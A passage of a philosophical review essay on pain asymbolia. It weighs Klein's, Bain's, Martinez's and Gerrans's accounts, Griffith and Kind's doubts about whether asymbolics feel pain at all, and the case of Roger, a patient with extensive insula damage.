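Bain also worries about what it means to accept the body's authority. If it only means being disposed to obey, then Klein's explanation of Abe's failure to obey is just that he isn't disposed to. If it means treating the body's commands as reasons, it may be too sophisticated for babies and animals, whose pains do motivate them. Bain answered a similar dilemma about care in 2014 by saying that care is a standing evaluation of the body that doesn't require concepts, and Klein could say much the same about acceptance.

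The location of pain poses a more specific problem for Klein's account. Klein holds that a pain feels as if it is in the hand partly because it directs the person's care to the hand. If asymbolics have lost this care, they should feel pains without a location. Bain sees no evidence that they do, and Anna H. could locate her pain well enough to know where to rub.

Klein and Bain can both say that Abe feels pain, that it isn't unpleasant and that he has stopped caring about his body. They still disagree about whether a pain that isn't unpleasant can motivate. Klein thinks it can, and cites the mild pains that make people shift in their chairs. Bain thinks those pains are mildly unpleasant. Asymbolia can't easily settle this disagreement, because Abe doesn't act on his pain on either view. Bain has the simpler explanation of why Abe neither winces nor withdraws, since he attributes both to the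 missing unpleasantness. But he has to hold that pains represent damage, which Aydede and others dispute.

### Thirst and disowned limbs

Schilder and Stengel reported that asymbolics drink when they are thirsty. But if thirst is unpleasant in the same way as pain, evaluativism seems to predict that asymbolics won't mind being thirsty.

Bain offers several possible replies. Evaluativism might not apply to thirst, or Abe might not be drinking for the usual reason. Bain also suggests that there are two kinds of bodily care, a concern that the body not be harmed and a concern that its needs be met. A healthy person has both, but brain damage might remove only the concern about harm.

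Thirst looks like a bigger problem for Klein. He also treats hunger, thirst and itch as commands from the body, so if Abe's body has lost its authority over him, thirst should not make him drink. Klein can also narrow the loss, and in his 2015 paper he says only that asymbolics have lost the capacity to care "in whatever way is relevant to pain". That saves the theory but makes its prediction of a wider breakdown harder to refute, because any intact reaction can be attributed to some other kind of care. Evidence from outside asymbolia that one kind of care can be lost without the other would help both philosophers.

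Some patients say that one of their limbs isn't theirs, a condition called somatoparaphrenia. Frédérique de Vignemont (2007) describes a woman, A.R., who, after damage to the right side of her brain, said that her left arm was her mother's and that she had found it in her bed. In "Pain and Bodily Care" (2015), de Vignemont uses cases of pain in disowned limbs to argue against both Bain and Klein. If such a pain still hurts and still motivates the patient, then pain may not seem to require her to care about the limb as part of her own body.

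Klein (2017), in *Pain, care, and the body*, replies that these counterexamples are weak and that the link between pain and care survives in a form consistent with de Vignemont's own views. The cases leave room for this reply because someone could disown a limb and still care what happens to it. A.R., for example, might have minded an injury to an arm she took to be her mother's.

An experiment that Daniele Romano describes for the International Association for the Study of Pain casts some doubt on this reply. The researchers moved a needle towards patients' hands and measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The anticipatory response was much weaker when the needle approached a disowned hand. This suggests that these patients are less concerned to protect that hand, or at least don't anticipate harm to it normally. If a pain in that hand hurts as much as any other, both Bain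 and Klein have a problem. But sweating is an indirect measure of care, and a patient might fail to anticipate the needle and still mind a great deal once it went in.

### Martinez's compromise

Martinez thinks Klein overlooks how disruptive a message can be even to someone who doesn't care about its content. One text message about the theft of a stranger's bicycle is easy to ignore, but a flood of them is not. A song stuck in someone's head can disrupt their concentration whatever the words mean. Abe's pain should be at least as distracting, however little he cares about his hand.

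The objection is a good one for severe or lasting pain, which Klein's theory gives a high priority. It is weaker for the recorded cases, in which examiners mostly used brief pricks and pinches. Martinez himself leaves open what an asymbolic with chronic pain would be like.

In Martinez's own model, pain processing runs in stages from information to command. The model joins imperativism to Grahek's view by treating the command as the painfulness. Norm's brain combines information about the water and his hand with information about his situation and goals to determine how serious the threat is and whether to issue the command. Martinez assigns this stage to the limbic system. A lesion there, or in the pathways leading to it, would leave Abe with the information but no command.

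On Klein's theory, by contrast, Abe receives the command and disregards it. Martinez can therefore explain why Abe's pain doesn't nag at him and why Abe calls it pain. Before his stroke, Abe had this kind of sensation only when he was in pain, so he would naturally go on using the word.

Martinez's account applies less clearly to the hammer. If the damaged stage also assesses threats that a person sees, a lesion might dull the reaction to those as well. Martinez doesn't develop this, though he allows that disregard for the body may be part of the explanation. A failure to react to a spoken warning is as hard for him to explain as it was for Grahek, because Abe could understand the warning, believe it and move his hand without any command from his pain system.

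## Whether asymbolics feel pain at all

Grahek, Klein, Bain and Martinez disagree about what is wrong with Abe's pain, but they all accept that he feels pain. Griffith and Kind think the case reports don't justify even that. They reject what they call the standard interpretation, that asymbolics have genuine pain without its affective component, and they trace it to Grahek. Their first argument is about the evidence, and two more are meant to show that the interpretation contradicts itself. Duval and Klein reply in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* (2025). They don't accept Grahek's explanation of asymbolia either, but they find Griffith and Kind's reasons for rejecting it weak.

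### What the patients said

Grahek wrote that the clinical evidence "unequivocally" and "incontestably" demonstrates pain without painfulness. Griffith and Kind answer by quoting more of that evidence. Anna H., who exclaimed "oh hurts, that hurts" in the famous scene, was less sure elsewhere in the same paper. An examiner pricked her left hand and asked, "Did that hurt?" She said it did, but that she didn't know what it really was. Maybe her heart hurt, she said, and touched her chest.

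The question was leading, and she put the pain in the wrong place, although a diagnosis of asymbolia is supposed to require normal pain perception. But at other times she rubbed the spots the examiners had pricked, so her ability to locate pain seems to have varied. Her earlier exclamation, as Griffith and Kind quote it, was not an answer to a question.

Other patients denied feeling pain. Schilder and Stengel described ten patients in *Asymbolia for Pain* (1931), two of whom remembered someone inflicting the pain but said they had not felt it. Schilder and Stengel concluded that the lesion made it impossible "to build up a full perception of pain". That sounds more like damage to pain itself than like a loss of painfulness that leaves the sensation intact.

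Jack Rubins and Emanuel Friedman, in a 1948 paper with the same title, used more than pinpricks. They injected histamine into their patients' veins and cut off the blood supply to muscles, which is normally very painful, and got the same inadequate reactions. One patient held a lighted match until it almost burned her fingers. Another sometimes said a feeble "ouch" but never pulled away. Two said repeatedly that a pinprick did not hurt, even when the examiner drew blood. When an examiner warned one woman that the needle would hurt, she replied that it "didn't hurt me". She could tell sharp from dull, and her sense of touch seemed otherwise normal.

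Some of these denials are ambiguous, because "hurt" can refer either to pain or to its painfulness. Grahek thinks asymbolics have a pain that doesn't hurt, and a patient with such a pain could truthfully say "didn't hurt me". But the ambiguity also weakens his own evidence. If "hurt" refers to painfulness, then Anna H. was reporting exactly what he thinks she lacked. The two patients from 1931 who said they had not felt the pain are harder to explain away.

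Language disorders make all of this testimony harder to use. Six of the ten patients in the 1931 paper had typical sensory aphasia, an inability to understand language, and five of the ten lost their asymbolia as their aphasia cleared up. Hemphill and Stengel wrote in 1940 that most asymbolics had some form of word deafness, and tentatively suggested that the two conditions were aspects of one syndrome. Griffith and Kind conclude that philosophers have relied too heavily on what these patients said. But if a patient can't understand questions about pain, her denials are no more reliable than her reports of it. Griffith and Kind also cite the 1948 paper as a rare report with little or no sign of aphasia, which makes the two denials of pain it records more credible than most of the remarks on either side.

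Duval and Klein agree that the reports are ambiguous, but they point out that some patients without aphasia described their experiences as pain. They also think some confusion is normal in people who know their experiences differ from the pains they used to have. In many of the papers Grahek used, nearly every patient gave some sign of admitting to pain at least once. Duval and Klein suggest that the few who never did should not have received a diagnosis of asymbolia. Grahek had already complained that doctors sometimes gave this diagnosis to people who were simply insensitive to pain.

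This is a reasonable way to treat the exceptions, but it has the same drawback as the way Berthier and colleagues selected their patients. If doctors exclude everyone who denies pain, it means little that the remaining patients all report it. A patient who says "it hurts" and one who says "it didn't hurt" may also be having the same experience and describing it differently.

The philosopher Thomas Park takes a middle position. In *On the alleged evidence for non-unpleasant pains* (2019), he defends the ordinary view that all pains are unpleasant. As Griffith and Kind summarize him, asymbolics feel pain that is still unpleasant, but drastically less so than normal pain. This fits the feeble "ouch", and also a patient from 1937 who said "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". It would also explain why the patients in the 1988 shock test eventually called the current intolerable, which is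 odd if nothing about it was unpleasant, though they may have found it intolerably intense in some other way. Park's view has more trouble explaining the patients who put their fingers into flames, unless the remaining unpleasantness was very slight.

Griffith and Kind argue that partial cases can't help the standard interpretation, because a patient who feels some pain is to that extent not asymbolic. But they assume that asymbolia is a loss of pain. If it is a loss of painfulness, as Grahek thought, then a patient with partial asymbolia feels pain and has lost only some of its painfulness.

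### Three claims that can't all be true

Suppose that the testimony were good. Griffith and Kind argue that the standard interpretation would still commit its defenders to three claims that can't all be true:

1. Pain is complex.
2. Asymbolia is not complex.
3. Asymbolia is pain.

If pain must have both a sensory and an affective component, then an experience with only the sensory component is just part of a pain. Calling it a pain attributes to the part what is true only of the whole, a mistake Griffith and Kind call a mereological fallacy. Grahek's position does seem inconsistent. He says that the asymbolic's sensation might strike people as only "mock pain", and he refuses to give up the idea that unpleasantness is essential to pain, but he also needs asymbolia to be a real case of pain if it is to reveal anything about pain's structure.

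Grahek could try giving up the third claim. He could then say that the asymbolic's experience isn't pain because something is missing from it, which would show that real pain has more than one part. Griffith and Kind reply that this doesn't follow, because a stroke might replace pain with a different sensation that was never a part of it. Grahek would already have to know that pain has such parts before he could treat the sensation as what remains of a pain.

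The argument depends on essentialism about pain, the view that there are conditions every pain must meet and that nothing else meets. Duval and Klein accept that the argument refutes the combination of essentialism and the standard interpretation, and they recommend dropping essentialism. They suggest that pain is what the philosopher Richard Boyd called a homeostatic property cluster kind. The members of such a kind usually share many properties because common causes keep those properties together, but no single property is required. Animals of one species resemble each other because they interbreed and face the same selective pressures. Nearly all humans have kidneys, but someone who has lost both and lives on dialysis is still human. In the same way, evolution, genes and development might produce states that typically have both a sensory and an affective component, and a state that lacked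 one component could still be a pain.

This reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that asymbolics feel pain. The person on dialysis has almost everything else typical of humans, but an asymbolic's experience, at least as Grahek describes it, lacks the distress, the avoidance and the lasting effect on behaviour, and shares little with ordinary pain except its quality. A cluster theorist still has to say how much can be missing before the state stops being a pain. The reply also rescues the standard interpretation by giving up part of Grahek's own defence of it, his claim that unpleasantness is essential to pain.

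The official definition of pain can't settle the matter either. The wording that the International Association for the Study of Pain adopted in 2020 calls pain "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" (reprinted in van Strien and Hollmann, *Pain Perception and Modulation*, 2025). That would exclude pain that isn't unpleasant. But according to one of the attached notes, doctors should respect a person's report of an experience as pain, and some asymbolics do report pain.

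Griffith and Kind's third argument is that Grahek ends up with the subjectivism he rejected. If the asymbolic's experience is a pain, then on his account only its distinctive quality can make it one. That quality would then be both necessary and sufficient for pain, as subjectivists claim. If Grahek denies this, he loses his reason for counting the experience as pain.

Grahek relied on the quality in this way, so the objection is fair to him. But Griffith and Kind are wrong to infer that pain would then be simple. A frame, two wheels and pedals may be enough to make something a bicycle, but most bicycles also have brakes. Likewise, the quality could be enough to make an experience a pain even if ordinary pains also contain unpleasantness. Grahek could keep his conclusion that ordinary pain is complex, though he would have to stop calling unpleasantness an essential part of it.

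### A deficit or a symptom

Griffith and Kind propose a deflationary view of asymbolia until there is better evidence. They think the reports have only three findings in common: patients can tell different noxious stimuli apart, they can tell when a stimulus would become painful for a healthy person, and they don't avoid it in the normal way. Otherwise the cases vary a great deal, even in the site of the damage, since two of the patients in the 1931 paper had lesions of the frontal lobe. Griffith and Kind suspect that asymbolia is a symptom of several different conditions. They compare it with muteness, which can come from losing language or from losing the larynx, so a doctor would learn little about one kind of mute patient by studying the other.

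*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* sensibly warns against treating all the patients as one group, but this doesn't support the claim in its title. A symptom can occur in several conditions and still be a pain in some or all of them.

Duval and Klein think the dispute is really about how to classify asymbolia. In their earlier history of the diagnosis, they traced the two ways of classifying it to two medical traditions. In one, German-speaking neurologists looked for specific deficits caused by damage to particular parts of the brain. Schilder and Stengel belonged to this tradition when they named pain asymbolia, and Grahek adopted their approach.

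French psychiatrists were more likely to describe clusters of symptoms. In 1880 Jules Cotard wrote about a patient, Miss X, who believed she could not die a natural death and would have to be burned alive. She also didn't react to being pricked with a pin. Cotard counted reduced sensitivity to pain among the typical symptoms of her condition, along with severe anxiety, suicidal behaviour and a belief that one's organs don't exist. In 1905 Gabriel Revault d'Allonnes described a woman called Alexandrine who complained she no longer felt any emotion towards her husband or child, though her heart beat faster when she expected her son. She said heat, cold and hunger had stopped affecting her, and she didn't respond to pinpricks over most of her body.

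It isn't clear whether these women felt pain but were indifferent to it or felt no pain at all, and Klein and Duval don't claim to know. Two later cases are closer to asymbolia. Paul Sollier reported in 1907 that one patient experienced a prick as if someone else were being pricked. A patient of Pierre Janet's spoke of "a pain that did not reach the soul". Klein's theory fits this tradition because he treats indifference to pain as one result of a wider loss of care for the body. Schilder seems to have moved in the same direction in his later book *The Image and Appearance of the Human Body* (1935), where he suggested that the pain becomes detached from the patient's image of her body, and so from her personality.

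The choice of tradition affects how much the weaknesses of the case reports matter. For someone looking for a specific deficit, rarity is no objection. Duval and Klein cite the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's principle that a single rigorously demonstrated case can establish a dissociation. They add that aphasia in other patients proves little, since a lesion can damage neighbouring regions that have different functions. This answers the complaint about too few cases well, but it requires at least one clean case, and the literature may not contain one. The 1988 patients are the best candidates, but Griffith and Kind think even they had something like aphasia or word deafness. Duval and Klein are also unconvinced by Ploner's patient, the other half of Grahek's double dissociation, noting that many readers think he had an ordinary pain that he couldn't locate well.

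Duval and Klein treat asymbolia as a syndrome, an extreme form of depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from one's own self, body or sensations. They mention an estimate that as many as 70 percent of people experience depersonalization at least once. That gives their view a much larger body of evidence, though most of it concerns people who are far less indifferent to pain than asymbolics. This evidence makes it more believable that pain can lose some of its force without disappearing, but we can't conclude from it that this happened to Anna H.

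### Pain that seems to belong to nobody

The philosopher Philip Gerrans has developed the comparison with depersonalization in most detail. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* (Gerrans 2020) starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Gerrans thinks the brain makes sense of signals from inside the body by attributing them to one lasting thing, the self. At the lowest level, this produces a feeling of being a body. At a higher level, the front part of the insula combines bodily signals with information about the person's situation and goals, which makes the signals feel significant, so that a racing heart feels like fear or excitement.

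On this account, an asymbolic's brain registers the damage and predicts distress, but the distress doesn't come. The patient has to make sense of the mismatch and feels as if the pain isn't happening to her. Gerrans compares her to people who recognize a familiar face but don't feel the usual familiarity, so the person they're looking at seems like a stranger.

This explanation required an underactive anterior insula, but researchers usually link asymbolia to damage in the posterior insula. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, places the fault at an earlier stage. The posterior insula normally helps the brain treat signals of damage as coming from the person's own body. If it fails to do so, the brain doesn't go on to work out what the damage means for the person, and no distress follows. Gerrans can then agree with Grahek that the affective response is missing and with Klein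 that the patient is detached from the pain, because the detachment causes the loss of affect.

The case reports offer only limited support for this attractive way of combining the two views. Gerrans writes of patients who say that their pain seems not to belong to them, but the example given, of someone who felt detached from a pain "as if it were somebody else's", comes from the literature on depersonalization. The asymbolics whom Griffith and Kind quote say that their pain is slight, unimportant or absent, and none of them says that it seems to be someone else's. Klein and Duval also note that writers on depersonalization came to emphasize how normally depersonalized patients react. Janet's patient said that his arm felt like withdrawing, an urge that asymbolics typically don't show.

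### Roger

All of these accounts give the insula or its connections an important role, so they can be tested against a patient who has lost almost all of his insula. Justin Feinstein and colleagues described such a patient, Roger, in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015). A viral brain infection at 28 destroyed 90 percent of his insula, 99 percent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, on both sides. He had severe amnesia, but his language and intelligence were normal, so his testimony doesn't have the problem that affects so many asymbolia reports.

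The researchers tested him when he was 55. On four days they put one of his hands in circulating water at 0 °C and asked him to keep it there as long as he could. A curtain hid the water, and they didn't tell him whether it would be cold or comfortably warm. He moved a slider to rate either how intense or how unpleasant the pain was. They repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because of his amnesia.

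Roger kept his hand in the cold water for an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for a group of 29 healthy men. The men's average would probably have been higher if the researchers hadn't stopped each trial at five minutes. Roger's pain ratings were 10, the maximum, in three trials and 8.7 in the fourth. He grimaced, his heart rate rose, and in one trial he shouted "I want it out!" In the warm water he reported no pain and kept his hand in for the full three minutes.

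Feinstein and colleagues suggest that Roger's pain was excessive and that the missing regions normally help to control pain. The comparison doesn't firmly establish this, because the healthy men were 29 years old on average and had no brain damage, and Roger was generally uninhibited in what he said. It is much harder to doubt that he found the water painful and unpleasant.

Roger's case shows that a person can feel unpleasant pain with no amygdala and very little insula. This counts against Geschwind's disconnection hypothesis, which holds that distress depends on signals reaching the amygdala.

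But Roger's brain had had 27 years to reorganize. Berthier and colleagues tested their patients soon after their strokes, and half of the patients in the 1931 paper recovered from asymbolia. Damage to the insula might remove painfulness at first, until other regions take over. Feinstein and colleagues think such a recovery is likely, and argue that it would still prove that the lost regions aren't necessary for unpleasant pain. That is true in the long run, but an intact brain might still rely on the insula, and its sudden loss might leave a person asymbolic for weeks or months. The 1988 lesions also often spread into neighbouring areas, including the secondary somatosensory cortex, which Roger still had on the left side. Damage to those areas could have caused the asymbolia.

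Gerrans disputes the usual reading of Roger. Because Roger reacts to a painful stimulus each time but can't learn to anticipate it, Gerrans infers that he has the behaviour and bodily feeling that go with pain without the full emotion. But Roger's amnesia or the loss of his amygdala might instead explain why he doesn't learn. His reaction to the water also seems as clear a sign of distress as he could have given. In an interview he said that how much a pain bothers you "might be enough to teach you not to do it again", so he understood the difference between a pain and its unpleasantness.

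The evidence from other lesions is also mixed. *Designing Brains for Pain* discusses patient B, who still felt pain despite extensive damage that included the insula, but whose doctors never tested his pain quantitatively. According to Feinstein and colleagues, only two studies have done such tests after a cingulotomy, and in both the patient rated painful heat or cold as more unpleasant than before. Damage to the posterior insula can even cause severe chronic pain. Two recent studies of stroke patients, *Pathological features of post-stroke pain* and *Post-stroke sensory hypersensitivity*, link insula damage to increased sensitivity, although the first also links it to reduced sensitivity to heat. Still, the insula is clearly involved in pain. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* reports that stimulating it electrically makes people feel pain, an effect otherwise known only from the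 secondary somatosensory cortex.

In *A Patient with a Unilateral Insular Lesion Showing Bilaterally Reduced Perception*, Nogami, Hanada and colleagues (2022) describe a 57-year-old man whose stroke damaged his right posterior insula. Like the 1988 patients, who also had damage to one hemisphere, he responded less than normal to noxious stimuli on both sides of his body. But Nogami and colleagues describe this as reduced perception of the stimuli. If they are right, a lesion in the region most often blamed for asymbolia weakened the sensation as well as the reaction, which is closer to what Griffith and Kind suspect than to pain without painfulness.
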